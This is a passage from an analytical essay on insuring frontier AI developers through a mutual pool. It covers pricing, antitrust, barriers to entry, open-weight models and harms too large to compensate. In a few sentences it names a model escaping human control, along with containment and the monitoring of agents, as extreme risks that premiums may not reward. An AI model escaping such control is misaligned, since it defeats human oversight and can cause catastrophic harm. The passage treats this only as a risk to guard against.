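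This is a good reply for a commercial insurer that limits its cover. A mutual has an extra advantage, since it can return the surplus if its premiums turn out to be too high. But if it underestimates one member's relative risk, the other members subsidise that member, and returning the surplus doesn't correct this. A mutual can therefore tolerate uncertainty about the general level of risk more easily than uncertainty about which member is the riskiest.

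### Rivals in one pool

As with peer review, A and B could use what the pool learns about C's models to compete with C. Some safety rules would also worry competition authorities. If the three leading developers agreed to delay new models by six months, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the agreement was for safety or profit.

An independent evaluator could examine C's models and tell the other members only what premium C should pay. But Weil argues that evaluators whom developers choose and pay will compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. He would require developers to buy liability insurance instead, since an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims.

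A developers' mutual falls between these two arrangements. A and B lose money if the evaluator is too lenient with C, but all three may prefer low standards for everyone.

The pool could also become a barrier to entry. Suppose a start-up, D, has $3bn and a 2% chance of an accident. The law requires it to carry $2bn of cover, which only the mutual sells. A fair premium would be $40m a year. The mutual could treat D's short record as a sign of a 6% risk and charge $120m, or refuse to admit D. If the mutual also required every member to spend $150m a year on safety, that would be 5% of D's money but only 0.4% of A's. The members might sincerely believe these terms were necessary, which would make abuse hard to prove.

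D should therefore have a right to join on published terms and to appeal to a regulator. Staff who don't work for any member should set the prices. Trout's proposal would reduce the problem by requiring cover only from a few leading developers. D could then start without joining, but its victims would have less protection, and its costs would jump once it became large enough for the requirement to apply.

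### Developers who never join

A foreign developer may have no office or assets in the country where its model causes harm. A government could make proof of cover a condition of selling there. That would work for a company that wants paying customers, but much less well for open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. The developer can't monitor every copy or recall the model after a flaw appears, and a user can remove its safeguards.

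Weil suggests that an insurer should review a developer's cover when the developer moves from selling access to a model to releasing its weights. This would give insured developers a reason to think carefully before release, but it would not affect uninsured developers or copies already in circulation.

Governments could instead require companies that host or deploy open models to buy insurance. A hospital using a foreign open model would then need its own insurance, and the insurer could inspect how the hospital used the model. But criminals running the model on their own computers would not buy insurance.

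The pool could agree to pay those victims too. If an outside developer's model had a 3% chance each year of causing a $12bn loss, covering it would add $0.36bn a year to the members' expected costs, a 50% increase, without making the outsider any more careful. The members would also be covering the losses of a competitor that avoids the costs of membership, which could push customers towards the uninsured model and increase the harm. General taxation seems a better way to fund this compensation than members' premiums, though the members might reasonably pay for defences that protect everyone.

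### Harms that no payment can repair

Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16tn. The three developers' combined $67bn would cover about 0.4% of a loss that large. Suppose they have a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing such a loss. The expected harm is $1.6bn a year, but the developers' own expected loss is only $6.7m, because they can't lose more than their $67bn. A safety measure that cost $50m a year and halved the chance would prevent $800m of expected harm a year but save the developers only about $3.4m, so they would have no financial reason to buy it, however they divided their losses.

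Some harms have no adequate price. Money can help the family of someone who dies, but it doesn't compensate the person who died. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so a sharing rule can matter only by changing what developers do beforehand. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but think that covering related risks may help control the risk of it.

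The best argument for this indirect effect is that the same precautions often guard against both ordinary breaches and catastrophes. Weil's examples are protecting models from theft, containing them during tests and monitoring what agents do. He notes that the Hugging Face breach involved weakened safeguards and a failure of containment, as the worst scenarios would. An insurer that pays for ordinary breaches therefore has reason to demand better containment.

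Some safety measures probably reduce extreme risks without reducing common ones. The pool's premiums will reward a measure that prevents common data leaks, but offer little reward for one that prevents only a model's escape from human control. Weil agrees that extreme risks are unlikely to affect premiums, since the insurer would be unable to pay for them either. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

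He also proposes punitive damages for near misses, large enough to make a developer face the cost of the catastrophe it almost caused. If there were 1,000 near misses for every $16tn disaster, damages of $16bn for each near miss would equal the expected harm. A and B could pay that, but C could not. With only 100 near misses per disaster, the damages would have to be $160bn, which none of them could pay. Courts would have to estimate this ratio for a disaster that had never happened.

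Such damages would also work against the pool. If members shared them by risk tolerance, C would pay only one-seventh of the penalty for its own near miss. But if C had to pay the whole penalty, it would have a strong reason to hide near misses, which are some of the best evidence the pool could have about C's risk. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring particular precautions, but it would need the technical expertise that Weil doubts governments have.
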